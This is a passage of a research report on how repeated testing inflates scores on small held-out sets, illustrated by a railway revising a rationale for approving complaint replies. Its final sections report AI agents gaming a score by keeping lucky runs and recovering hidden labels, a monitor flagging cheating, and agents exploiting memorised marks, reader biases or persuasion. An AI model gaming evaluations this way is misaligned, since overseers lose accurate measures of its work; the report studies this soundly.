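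Protection also requires a lot of data. Zheng estimates, leaving out constants and logarithms, that limiting the error to 1 point takes about a million samples, and doubts that this would be worthwhile when competitors could train on those samples instead. But nobody had found an attack as damaging as the bound allows, so the Ladder may work better than the bound implies.

### Limiting the length of the rationale

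The count works equally well if the limit is on what the reviser may write. Suppose the railway decides in advance that its rationale can have at most 32 tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read. There are then finitely many possible rationales, and the correction covers all of them, so the reviser may query the held-out set as often as they like and even read every failed reply. A limit on the answers can't allow such free access, but it does let the reviser write at any length.

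With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Bertran and colleagues' formula allows for a list of 50,000³³ texts of up to 32 tokens. For 400 approvals, the margin is then 67 points, which is too wide for the guarantee to be useful. A margin of 5 points would require about 72,000 approvals. To get a margin of 10 points from 400 approvals, the list could contain at most 74 rationales.

This is very pessimistic, because nearly all of those texts are gibberish. Bertran and colleagues suggest using a language model to give each text a probability p, chosen without reference to the held-out set, and replacing the count with −ln p. Likely texts then get a narrower margin than unlikely ones. If the language model gives each of the 32 tokens a probability of one in eight on average, the margin falls to 30 points at n = 400, and a margin of 5 points requires about 14,000 approvals. They say it is an open question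 how to construct suitable probabilities for texts written by AI agents.

The count also treats two wordings as different rationales even when an executor would make the same predictions from both. For example, "admits the fault" and "accepts blame" count as two rationales, but trying both gives the reviser hardly any extra chance of a lucky score.

Even with an empty guarantee, a 32-token limit would keep out most of the railway's 40 narrow exceptions, which would take several hundred tokens.

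### What research agents could pass on in 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues also used short texts to study why repeated testing often causes little overfitting. They suspected that successful machine learning methods are simple enough to describe in a few words, and so can contain little information about the held-out set.

They tested this with AI agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus, on eight tasks. The agents predicted incomes from census records, classified synthetic gene data, judged the sentiment of sentences, recognised images in two collections, and trained one model to generate images and another to predict text. In the eighth task, which is the closest to approvals, the agents trained a reward model to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

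Each experiment had three stages:

1. An *explorer* edited a training program, trained a model and received its score on a held-out set. It did this up to several hundred times. Each new best score was a checkpoint.
2. For each checkpoint, a *compressor* read the explorer's records and described its strategy in at most 64 tokens, and again in at most 32.
3. A *reproducer*, a new agent with no memory of the search, received only this description and the training data. It built a model without access to the held-out set or the explorer's code.

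The researchers counted a reproduction as successful if its score on the held-out set was no more than 5% worse than the explorer's, in relative terms. With 32 tokens, the reproducers succeeded at 38 of 41 checkpoints, including all four for the reward model. They also succeeded at 38 with 64 tokens. The three failures were all in image recognition.

The descriptions were mostly technical shorthand. For the text-prediction task, "12L 768" meant a network with 12 layers of width 768. The explorer on that task had made about 30 unusual choices. The researchers tried shorter and shorter descriptions, each with five reproducers, and performance held up at 16 tokens but dropped sharply at eight. On the six tasks tested with an empty description, reproducers did about as well as the explorer's first attempt. The descriptions therefore contained information the agents didn't already have.

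The 5% allowance is generous for the reward model. Pure guessing gives an error of 0.693, and the explorer's first checkpoint had an error of 0.672 on data that no agent could query. Five per cent of 0.672 is 0.034, which is more than the 0.021 difference between guessing and the first checkpoint. Matching that checkpoint is therefore weak evidence. Matching the later checkpoints is stronger evidence, because no reproducer with an empty description came close to them.

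In a separate experiment, explorers received only the one-bit answers. They did as well as or slightly better than explorers who saw scores on all eight tasks. For the five classification tasks, the 95% margins were between 0.6 and 2.5 points, and the held-out scores differed from scores on unused data by at most 1.9 points. But these tasks had between 5,000 and 50,000 held-out examples. With 400 examples, chance would determine many more of the comparisons.

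### Provoking overfitting on purpose

If short descriptions can't carry much information about the held-out set, gains from overfitting should disappear when a new agent tries to reproduce them. To test this, Bertran and colleagues encouraged the explorers to overfit. They told the explorers to maximise the held-out score by any means and let them read the held-out examples with their labels. For some tasks they also shrank the held-out set, in one case to 200 examples, or added random errors to the labels. The explorers responded by training on the held-out examples.

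Of 102 checkpoints, 38 scored more than 10% better on the held-out set than on unused data, and the researchers classed these as overfitted. Reproducers with 128-token descriptions fell more than 5% short of the explorer at all 38. They also fell short at 6 of the other 64.

Catching all 38 was fairly easy, because a reproducer that has never seen the held-out examples should do about as well on them as on any other new data. If the explorer's advantage on those examples is over 10%, the reproducer will nearly always trail by more than 5%. The experiment does show that the agents couldn't fit the advantage into 128 tokens, but training on the test examples is an extreme form of overfitting. The railway's 13 lucky revisions raised agreement from 72% to 79%, a relative gap of 9.7%, which would have been too small to count as overfitting.

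A failed reproduction can be a false alarm. Three checkpoints failed to reproduce in the ordinary runs, where the researchers saw no overfitting. An investigator therefore can't tell from a failed reproduction alone whether the original was overfitted or just hard to describe.

Bertran and colleagues say that their length guarantee covers only the reproducer's model. A successful reproduction is evidence that the explorer's strategy was simple, but it doesn't give a margin of error for the explorer's own model. An agent that had memorised the held-out data in training could also get around both restrictions.

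### Would it work for rationales?

A rationale is a short text that someone else can apply, so the railway could try something similar. One person would summarise the finished rationale in 32 tokens. A new writer, who had never seen the held-out set or its scores, would then write a full rationale from the summary and the original training approvals. If the old rationale scored 82% because of 40 narrow exceptions, the new one would probably fall back to around 72%. It should do nearly as well as the old one if the 82% came from the clause about missed funerals, since the summary could mention funerals.

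The study gives only indirect support for this. Even for the reward model, the agents compressed a training recipe, such as the model's size and settings, and left out any reasons for people's preferences. The reproducer then learned those preferences from 160,000 training examples. A new writer at the railway would learn from a few hundred approvals, so the summary would have to include much more of the content. People's reasons may also be complicated. A rationale that needs 300 tokens to cover lateness, refunds, bereavement and rude staff would fail the test even if every clause were right.

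The railway should also check how a new executor scores without a summary, as Bertran and colleagues did with empty descriptions.

The test can also miss the kind of overfitting that revisers are most likely to produce. The best of the hundred worthless surname rules would fit into 32 tokens, and a new executor would get the same lucky 56% on the same 400 approvals. The eight lucky exceptions about pairs of features, such as a travelling child and a long letter, would fit into 128 tokens in shorthand and would also pass the test. Luck matters less with 5,000 held-out approvals, but with 400, reproducing the score doesn't rule out a lucky choice, so the railway would need to test the rationale on new approvals.

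## What happened when test sets were collected again

Testing a rationale on new approvals is the most direct way to find out how much of its score was luck. Machine learning researchers have run similar checks on image collections that their field had reused for years. Scores usually fell, sometimes by more than 10 points, but the best systems on the old images were nearly always among the best on the new ones. Most of the researchers concluded that adaptive overfitting was small. However, these test sets had at least 25 times as many examples as the railway's 400, and some of the exceptions in a large survey of competitions had very small test sets.

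### How to read a drop

A *fresh set* is a collection of new approvals that have influenced no rationale so far. To build one, the railway would repeat its original procedure, with similar complaints, similar readers and the same instructions. Suppose a much-revised rationale scores 81% on the old set and 67% on the fresh one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split such a drop into three parts. In this report's terms, they are:

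- the *adaptivity gap*, which is the old score minus the true agreement among letters and readers like the original ones;
- the *distribution gap*, which is the change in true agreement because the new letters or readers differ from the old ones;
- the sampling error of the fresh set.

Sampling error is easy to calculate, but we can tell how much of the rest of a rationale's drop is adaptive overfitting only by comparing several rationales. The table shows four wordings from one series of revisions, leaving out sampling error.

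| Wording | Old set | Fresh set, if its letters are harder to predict | Fresh set, if all the gains were luck | Fresh set, if both are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, before any test | 72% | 67% | 72% | 67% |
| After 10 tests | 75% | 70% | 72% | 67% |
| After 30 tests | 78% | 73% | 72% | 67% |
| After 60 tests | 81% | 76% | 72% | 67% |

If the new letters are simply harder, every wording loses 5 points and the last one is still the best. If the gains were luck, the first wording loses nothing and the last one loses 9 points, so the ranking disappears.

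Nobody wrote the first wording in response to the old set, so its drop can't come from adaptive overfitting. When the new letters are harder and there is also overfitting, the last wording loses 14 points and the first loses 5, so overfitting accounts for 9 of the 14 points. This assumes that harder letters affect all the wordings equally.

### New images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht and colleagues applied this method to two collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet has larger ones in a thousand classes. Researchers had competed on both for almost ten years, often using the test images themselves to adjust their models' settings.

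The team collected new images from the original sources and followed the documented procedures for choosing and labelling them. For CIFAR-10, two of the researchers took the place of the original student labellers. For ImageNet, they hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, as the original team had done. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, then tested models from across a decade on them.

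| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (an early neural network) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |

Every model did worse on the new images, but the rankings hardly changed. Each extra point a model scored on the old images came with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. If later models did better only because they fit the old images, these figures should be below 1. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that adaptive overfitting was an unlikely explanation for the drops.

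A figure above 1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because harder images move the best models away from the 100% ceiling and so widen the differences between models. Recht and colleagues describe this simply by assuming that each model has a skill, each image has a difficulty, and accuracy depends on the difference between them through the bell curve function Φ. If we use Φ to convert each accuracy in the table to a position on the bell curve, both CIFAR-10 models fall by 0.45 standard deviations, so harder images alone could have produced the 1.7. On ImageNet, the best model falls by 0.36 and AlexNet by 0.31. A little adaptive overfitting could explain why the later model fell further, but so could greater variation in difficulty among the new images.

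Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't rule out adaptive overfitting that causes about the same drop in accuracy for every model. They suggest that detecting it would require a new test set from exactly the same distribution as the old one.

### How re-collection can make a test harder

The largest source of uncertainty was the step in which people judged the images. At least ten Mechanical Turk workers saw each candidate image for ImageNet and selected it if they thought it showed the right object. The share who selected an image is its *selection frequency*. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new test set from the same pool of candidates. When they matched the old images' selection frequencies, accuracy fell by an average of 11.8 points. When they required a frequency of at least 0.7, it fell by 3.2 points, and when they took the most frequently selected images,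 it rose by 2.1. All three versions had correct labels, so a seemingly minor choice about which images to keep changed accuracy by about 14 points.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching itself had made the new images harder. They explain the problem with two piles of coins, one of rigged coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads each time. Their results match those of the rigged coins, but about half of them will land tails on the next flip.

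The original ImageNet team had already thrown out unclear pictures, while the new candidates came from an ordinary photo search. So if an old picture and a new one both had a measured frequency of 0.75, the new one was more likely to have got there by luck.

To test this, Engstrom and colleagues collected new selections from 40 workers per image. In the original measurements, the new images seemed slightly clearer than the old ones (73% against 71%), but with the new selections they were less clear (80.7% against 85.2%). After correcting for this difference, the researchers estimated that accuracy dropped by 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, instead of 11.7. They don't know how much of the 3.6 points comes from adaptive overfitting.

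The correction also weakens the evidence from the rankings. After it, each extra point on the old images corresponded to 1.01 extra points on the new ones, with a margin of 0.09. The true value could therefore be slightly below 1, which would be a sign of mild overfitting.

The railway would have the same problem if its original 400 replies were ones that readers had clearly agreed about. Suppose it looked for new replies that five out of five readers approved of. A reply that only 70% of all readers like would pass 17% of the time, and even a perfect rationale would be wrong about it for three readers in ten. The fresh set would be harder than the old one, and every rationale would appear overfitted. The problem doesn't arise if the railway drew both sets at random and filtered neither.

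### The lost MNIST digits

New test examples already existed for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from the 1990s. Its creators prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed them in *Cold Case* by working out how the creators had cropped and resized the original scans.

The missing digits came from the same preparation as the published ones, so the comparison is much better controlled than those for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It is still imperfect because only 48 people wrote almost half of the published test digits, although Yadav and Bottou note that these digits are very neat and cause few errors.

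After 25 years of experiments on the published digits, error rates were slightly higher on the recovered ones. They rose from 2.95% to 3.19% for a simple method that copies the label of the most similar training digits, and from 0.24% to 0.32% for the best neural network. The ranking of the methods was almost unchanged. Yadav and Bottou conclude that repeated use does make a test set less reliable, but that the problem is "far less severe than feared" and a change in the type of data is much more dangerous.

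The increases look small partly because the error rates were already low. Relative to the old number of errors, they range from 8% to 43%. If the railway's rationale made a third more errors on a fresh set, as the best network did, its agreement would fall from 72% to about 63%. The same ratio may not hold for approvals, but a drop of a tenth of a point on MNIST doesn't show that drops elsewhere will be tiny.

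Yadav and Bottou also explain why rankings stay reliable for longer than scores. When two systems are tested on the same examples, only the examples on which exactly one of them is right affect the comparison. Suppose that two of the railway's wordings differ on 30 of the 400 replies. By their formula, one wording is better with 95% confidence if it is right on at least 20 of the 30, a lead of 2.5 points. The margin for a single score is 6.8 points.

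The advantage shrinks with repeated use. With 50 comparisons planned in advance, the winner would need 24 of the 30. If the writer chooses each comparison after seeing earlier results, the correction for planned comparisons no longer applies, for the same reason it failed for the majority vote of surname rules.

### Competitions with a hidden half

Kaggle randomly splits each competition's test set into public and private examples. Competitors see only their public scores until the competition ends, so the private examples serve as a fresh test set. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Because the split is random, both sets should have the same distribution, so a consistent difference between the two scores is good evidence of adaptive overfitting.

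The study looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In 33 of them, private scores rose almost exactly in step with public ones. The exception was a competition on recognising the surface under a robot, where the organisers confirmed that the split had not been properly random.

The researchers then looked at the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst. In a competition to predict which insurance policy a customer would buy, public scores were about 1 point too high. Predictions in this competition were only about 55% accurate, which makes it more like human approvals than handwritten digits are. With 59,657 public examples, sampling error alone probably can't account for a whole point. If the excess shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, 1 point there corresponds to about 12 points on 400 approvals. This extrapolation is very rough,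 because competitors made 24,532 submissions and the difference may have other causes.

Two other competitions had larger differences among the top submissions. One had a public test set of only 90 examples. The other had about 4,000 test examples, but they were brain recordings from seven people. The researchers treat both as outliers, because small test sets make scores noisy and help competitors work out which examples are public. These two cases are the most relevant to the railway, particularly if a handful of readers supplied all 400 approvals.

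The large competitions also showed a faint sign of overfitting. The researchers calculated how often a random split would produce a gap as large as the one observed. Gaps that would rarely arise by chance were most common among the top submissions and least common among each team's first submission, as one would expect if competitors were adapting to the public scores. With so many examples, though, even a tiny gap is statistically significant.

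A more recent review, *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), also finds that public and private scores generally move together, although both can vary considerably.

### Tuning on the test set on purpose

The latest evidence comes from an experiment that deliberately broke the usual rule against choosing a model's settings on the test set. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five tasks. For each type of model, they tried 30 random combinations of settings, such as how fast the model learns. They picked the best combination once by its score on a separate validation set and once by its score on the test set. They repeated this 30 times with different splits of the data. The difference between the two picks' test scores estimates how much a researcher gains by choosing on the test set.

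The average gain from picking by test score was between 0.1 and 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and between 0.7 and 1.6 points on MNIST-1D, a small artificial dataset. On MRPC, where a model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, it was between 1.0 and 1.6 points. Most of the gains were smaller than the ordinary variation between repeated runs. They were statistically significant for every model on every task, but this isn't informative, because the pick with the highest test score can't score lower than the other pick.

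The gains were small partly because both methods often picked the same settings. This happened in almost half of the CIFAR-10 runs but only about an eighth of the MRPC runs. MRPC is the most similar of the three to approvals, since it is a small dataset with two possible answers.

When the researchers chose every model's settings on the test set, the rankings stayed almost the same. They therefore argue that the practice is fairly harmless if everyone does it, and that researchers should report it openly. But tuning only MRPC's second-placed model on the test set would have put it first, with 87.1% against the leader's 86.2%. Comparing a rationale revised fifty times with a rival's first draft is unequal in the same way.

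Fregonara and colleagues also point out that random search is a weak test of adaptive overfitting, because earlier scores don't affect what is tried next. It resembles writing 30 rationales in advance and keeping the best, whereas someone revising a rationale changes the wording in response to the last result.

### When revision makes things worse

An inflated score does not harm the rationale itself if the reviser still ends up with the best wording. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) therefore measures *overtuning*, which happens when the search replaces a truly better version with one that only scores better. The paper defines its size as the true error of the current choice minus the lowest true error among all versions that have had the best score at any point so far.

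Suppose the railway's first wording has a true agreement of 72%, and the clause about missed funerals raises it to 80%. The reviser then adds narrow exceptions that raise the held-out score but lower true agreement to 76%. The overtuning is 4 points, half of the 8 points gained. If true agreement fell to 68% instead, the railway would be better off with its first wording.

Schneider and colleagues looked for overtuning in seven published collections of tuning experiments. Among the runs where tuning had found a real improvement at some point, about 60% had no overtuning. In about 10%, the final choice was worse than the first version tried. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected more than half of the runs.

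With repeated testing, the reviser usually makes some real progress but overstates it. One run in ten leaves the reviser worse off than before. That is a high rate, especially for a failure the reviser can't see, since the leading version's held-out score rises in these runs too.

### Tests based on human judgements

Image labels and purchases are very different from approvals. Judgements of search results are somewhat closer, because people have to decide whether a page is relevant to a query. *MS MARCO* (2021) describes a check on a public leaderboard that ranked search systems on 5,793 queries. Every participant had also run their system on some additional queries, and the organisers used 45 of these as a private test. The system that came first on the public queries had an expected rank of fourth on the private ones by one standard measure and third by another.

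This might be overfitting, but 45 queries are too few to tell. The order of similar systems on such a small set depends largely on chance, which can only move the leader down. The leader did worse still when the organisers used more complete relevance judgements from TREC, a series of evaluations for search systems. The organisers note that some of the systems may have trained on TREC's judgements from the year before, which would have given those systems an advantage unrelated to the leaderboard.

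Selective reporting can produce a similar drop. Suppose a company enters ten equally good versions of a chatbot on a website where people vote for the better of two replies. Each version gets 400 votes of its own, and the company publishes only the highest score. That score will be about 54% on average, though each version would win 50% of its votes in the long run. The published version's score will probably fall in the next round of voting, even though nobody revised it or used the same votes twice.

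*Contamination* is another possible cause. If the language model that applies a rationale saw the old letters and the readers' marks during training, it will do better on those letters regardless of the rationale. Running the model on both sets without a rationale would help to detect this. A lower score on the new letters could not then be due to the rationale's wording, although it could still mean that the new letters are harder.

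None of these studies tested written rationales. The second round of OpenAI's CoVal project is closer, since researchers compared people's written criteria with newly collected rankings. But they had not repeatedly revised the criteria against the first rankings, and they changed the replies as well as some of the raters. We therefore can't use it to estimate how much a rationale's score would fall after fifty revisions against the same approvals.

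### Do the reasons for mild overfitting apply to approvals?

The simplest reason is the size of the test sets. The table, calculated with the formulas for the surname rules, shows how much luck would add to the scores of a hundred worthless yes-or-no rules on test sets as large as those in the studies.

| Examples in the test set | Luck in the best of 100 rules | Luck in their majority vote |
|---|---|---|
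| 90 (the smallest Kaggle outlier) | 13.2 points | 30.0 points |
| 400 (the railway) | 6.3 points | 15.5 points |
| 3,171 (a Kaggle speech competition) | 2.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 10,000 (MNIST and CIFAR-10) | 1.3 points | 3.2 points |
| 50,000 (ImageNet) | 0.6 points | 1.4 points |

Even the majority vote, which someone would have to build on purpose, gains only 1.4 points on a test set the size of ImageNet's. We should therefore expect little overfitting there, and finding little doesn't show that 400 approvals could be reused as many times. Scores on approvals are also noisier than scores on digits. At 72% agreement, the standard error of a score on 400 approvals is 2.2 points, compared with 0.1 points for a system that reads 99% of 10,000 digits correctly.

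Another explanation is that researchers keep testing very similar systems. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. Chance affects the scores of similar models in similar ways, so testing many of them is less likely to overfit the test set than testing the same number of unrelated ones.

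Mania and colleagues calculate that about 257,000 models fixed in advance could be tested on ImageNet with every score within 1 point of the truth, at 95% confidence. Accounting for the similarity between models multiplies this number by four. Rewordings of one rationale are probably even more alike than image models are, because a wording that changes 30 of the railway's 400 predictions leaves the other 92.5% unchanged. But the railway can test only 74 rationales fixed in advance, even with a margin of 10 points, and four times as many would still be fewer than 300.

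Similarity between versions also protects less against overfitting when changes build up in one direction. Each of the 40 narrow exceptions changed a single prediction, so every version was almost identical to the one before. The last version made the same prediction as the first on 90% of the replies, but its score was 10 points higher without any real improvement. Mania and colleagues prove a version of their result for adaptive testing, but it requires a small group of rationales to approximate every rationale the reviser might have tested. A reviser who can write an exception for any failed reply is unlikely to meet this condition.

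The number of possible answers matters too. Learning that a prediction is wrong leaves 999 possibilities on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, but only one when predicting approvals. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt proved that worst-case overfitting is milder with more classes, and there is some experimental support for this. Schneider and colleagues summarise a study of 64 datasets by Schröder and others, which found less overfitting to the validation set on tasks with more than two classes than on two-class tasks. The larger gains on MRPC are consistent with this, but MRPC's small size could also explain them.

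That leaves the behaviour of the people doing the testing. The worst-case attacks require someone to remember every score and combine them all. Mania and colleagues cite Zrnic and Hardt, who proved better guarantees for analysts with natural limits, such as being unable to make full use of old results. Researchers may also overfit less because they attend only to clear improvements, as Blum and Hardt suggest, and because successful strategies fit into a few words, as Bertran and colleagues found.

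These limits probably apply to a person who rewrites a rationale from memory after each score, but they don't apply to a writer who keeps a spreadsheet of every wording and every failed reply. In Schröder's study, a search program that used its earlier scores to decide what to try next overfitted the validation set more than random search did, and the overfitting grew with the number of attempts. A larger validation set reduced the overfitting that came from picking the best score, but the overfitting that came from adapting to earlier scores could persist. The program still found slightly better models than random search did, so people will have good reasons to use such programs to revise rationales.

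## When an AI is trained or set to pass the test

An AI agent set to raise a rationale's held-out score differs from a human reviser in four ways. It can test far more wordings. It can work out the readers' marks from the scores. It may know something about those marks before the first query, either from memorising them or from having a good model of the readers' biases. And it may be able to influence the readers. Noisy scores and one-bit answers limit only what the agent learns from its queries, so they don't stop it from using prior knowledge or influencing the readers.

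| What an AI reviser may add | Do noisy or one-bit answers limit it? | Would new approvals from similar readers expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Far more queries and candidates | Yes, if all copies share one limit | Yes |
| Recovery of held-out marks from scores | Yes | Yes |
| Memorised held-out marks | No | Yes, if the AI has never seen the new marks |
| A good model of the readers' biases | No | No |
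| Influence on the readers | No | Only if the AI has not influenced the new readers |

Training an AI to pass the test adjusts the model itself after each reward, unlike giving an agent a score to raise. If the reward is 1 when a prediction matches a reader's mark and 0 when it doesn't, every reward reveals a mark. The approvals used for rewards are therefore training data, and the railway would need other approvals for its held-out set.

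### Nine agents and one test set

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 a research problem and a score to raise. The problem was to train a strong model using only the labels of a weaker one, which stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. The main dataset consisted of pairs of chatbot replies, and the strong model had to predict which reply the annotators preferred. The score was the *performance gap recovered*,

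(s − w) / (c − w).

Here w is the weak model's accuracy, c is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and s is the strong model's accuracy after training with the agents' method. If w were 60% and c were 80%, a score of 0.23 would mean that s was 64.6%, and a score of 0.97 would mean that s was 79.4%.

Wen and colleagues removed all the labels from the agents' workspaces. The agents could send predictions to a remote server as often as they liked, and it returned only scores. They shared findings and code with each other. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 combined hours of work that cost about $18,000.

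Wen and colleagues say that unlimited scoring turned the test set "essentially" into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods, so the 0.97 does not estimate performance on new data. The agents also gamed the score in several ways, such as keeping lucky runs and recovering some of the hidden labels. None of the researchers had predicted this, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers detected and disqualified the gamed entries.

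Limiting submissions suppressed the gaming only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under any more practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and kept gaming. The railway shouldn't rely on a limit alone either. Counting the possible transcripts gives a margin of 28 points for ten exact scores on 400 approvals, and 11.5 points for ten yes-or-no answers.

The guarantees for noisy and one-bit answers still hold when the revisers are AI agents, as long as all the agents share one limit. Agents working in parallel might use it up within an hour.

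To test whether the gains were real, Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding problems, changing only the methods' settings. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still twice the best human-tuned result. The other recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding results worse. The best method's gains can't have come mainly from accidents of the chat test set, because those wouldn't have recurred in mathematics.

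A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, improved the result by only half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat data, so the best method may not have been tested at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect they applied the method poorly, and also warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents worked with.

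A reason for approving of complaint letters has no equivalent in mathematics, so the closest test for the railway would be another company's letters, marked by different readers.

### When the gains carried over

Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 retrain small language models that had a particular fault, such as deceiving or flattering their users. Five agents worked on each of ten faults. A separate program tested every retrained model on three to five benchmarks. The agents never saw the test examples, and they submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, which makes it harder to work out individual answers from the scores.

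The program measured what share of the possible improvement a method had achieved on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of these shares (for three benchmarks, the cube root of their product). A method that achieves 30%, 30% and 0% has an ordinary average of 20% but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents gained nothing from a method that left any benchmark unimproved.

For each fault, Chen and colleagues kept another benchmark hidden from the agents. The leading method beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten faults. If luck alone gave it roughly even odds in each comparison, that would happen about one time in a thousand. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. They held for almost every fault in audits with Petri, a tool that uses one AI to invent new conversations to provoke the fault in another.

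The variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered, because the agents' gains did not generalise when they worked on only one. The railway could add similar variety by using several panels and several kinds of complaint, and accepting a new wording only if it does better on all of them. It would need more approvals, because dividing 400 into four groups leaves a margin of almost 14 points for each.

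Chen and colleagues show that real gains carried over, but not that the scores were accurate. Each leading method was the best of about 150, and they acknowledge that this inflates its score. The benchmarks averaged about 200 examples each, and some of the hidden ones were closely related to the visible ones. For power seeking, for example, the hidden benchmark used other games from the same collection. The audits are a cleaner test because nobody used them to choose a method, but their judge was another Claude model.

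In a smaller trial, an agent raised the audit score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent was trying to raise that same audit score over more than 50 attempts, so the trial doesn't settle whether such gains carry over to production models, which was the weak point of the April study.

The researchers also had a monitor read the agents' records. It flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and 26 of those were only reruns of the same method in the hope of a better score. None became a reported result. Chen and colleagues caution that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

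As a safeguard, the program rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but with 200 examples it could detect a fall in the ability to follow instructions only if it exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points. The measured ability fell for all ten leading methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and every one passed. The agents had no incentive to prevent falls too small to be detected. If the railway added a pass-or-fail check on politeness to its test, it should expect an optimised reviser to let politeness fall as far as the check allows.

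### What the AI knows before the first query

Language models learn from public text, which may include the approvals that someone later uses as a held-out set. If the railway had once published its 400 letters with the readers' marks, an AI might remember 100 of the marks. A rationale with 72% agreement would be wrong on about 28 of those, and the AI could write a narrow exception for each. The rationale would then score 79% on its first query, while its true agreement stayed at about 72%. Noise and limits on queries can't prevent this, because the AI didn't need a query to learn the marks. The margin for a single test doesn't apply either, because the rationale was never independent of the held-out set.

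Wen and colleagues screened their datasets to make sure a model couldn't solve them by recalling its training data. For a rationale, the more reliable remedy is to collect approvals after the AI's training cutoff and keep them unpublished.

New approvals won't reveal that an AI is relying on the readers' biases if the new readers share those biases. If the railway's readers favour long letters without realising it, an AI that knows this could write the rationale "Readers approve of thorough replies". An executor that takes "thorough" to mean long would then score well with any number of similar panels. The railway could test whether length alone earns approval by showing readers long and short versions of the same letter.

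Similarly, in the April study, the agents found regularities in the mathematics and coding data that predicted the labels without help from the weak model. Methods based on these regularities also did well on test data that the researchers had chosen to be different. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* reports a direct test of whether people prefer the models an agent selects. Prolific gave Claude Opus 4.7 a small language model and 50 attempts to improve it by training on preferences. Claude was scored on the model's agreement with held-out labels from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which OpenAI's GPT-4, not people, had compared the replies. A researcher then asked Claude to review its attempts and propose something it hadn't tried, which produced two more versions. Finally, 305 people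 compared replies from the different versions without knowing which was which, and gave 1,507 judgements.

| Version | Agreement with held-out labels | How often people preferred it to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50.0% | |
| Default settings | 46.4% | 52.7% |
| The agent's own choice | 49.2% | 52.1% |
| First version after the researcher's prompt | 62.8% | 66.4% |
| Second version after the researcher's prompt | 64.8% | 59.7% |

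The win rate for the agent's own choice has a 95% interval of 43% to 61%, so people may not have preferred it. But the agent had also failed to raise its score, reaching 50.8% once and failing to repeat the result. This part of the study therefore provides little evidence about whether people like models with inflated scores. The later versions are more informative, because their scores were much higher and people did prefer them to the untrained model.

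Prolific argues that the highest-scoring version had begun to copy GPT-4's preference for long, heavily structured replies, because the version with the next-highest score did better with people overall. The evidence is thin, since the higher-scoring version won 52.1% of the time when people compared the two directly. Prolific also reports a rank correlation of 0.80 between the scores and people's preferences across the four trained versions, but with only four items, a correlation at least that high arises by chance one time in six.

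Prolific's *When does an AI metric agree with humans?* breaks its results down by type of prompt, which gives a better idea of how far GPT-4's preferences differ from people's. People preferred the reply from the lower-scoring model in 183 of 427 cases (43%). For prompts that called for an emotional tone, they did so in 24 of 40 (60%). Prolific has the same commercial interest here as in its HUMAINE study, and it ran the agent only once.

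### Changing the readers' minds

An AI can also raise its score by changing what the readers think. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with skilled human persuaders. In the first, members of the public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

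The AI's advantage seems to come from giving more information. It wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and people seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false.

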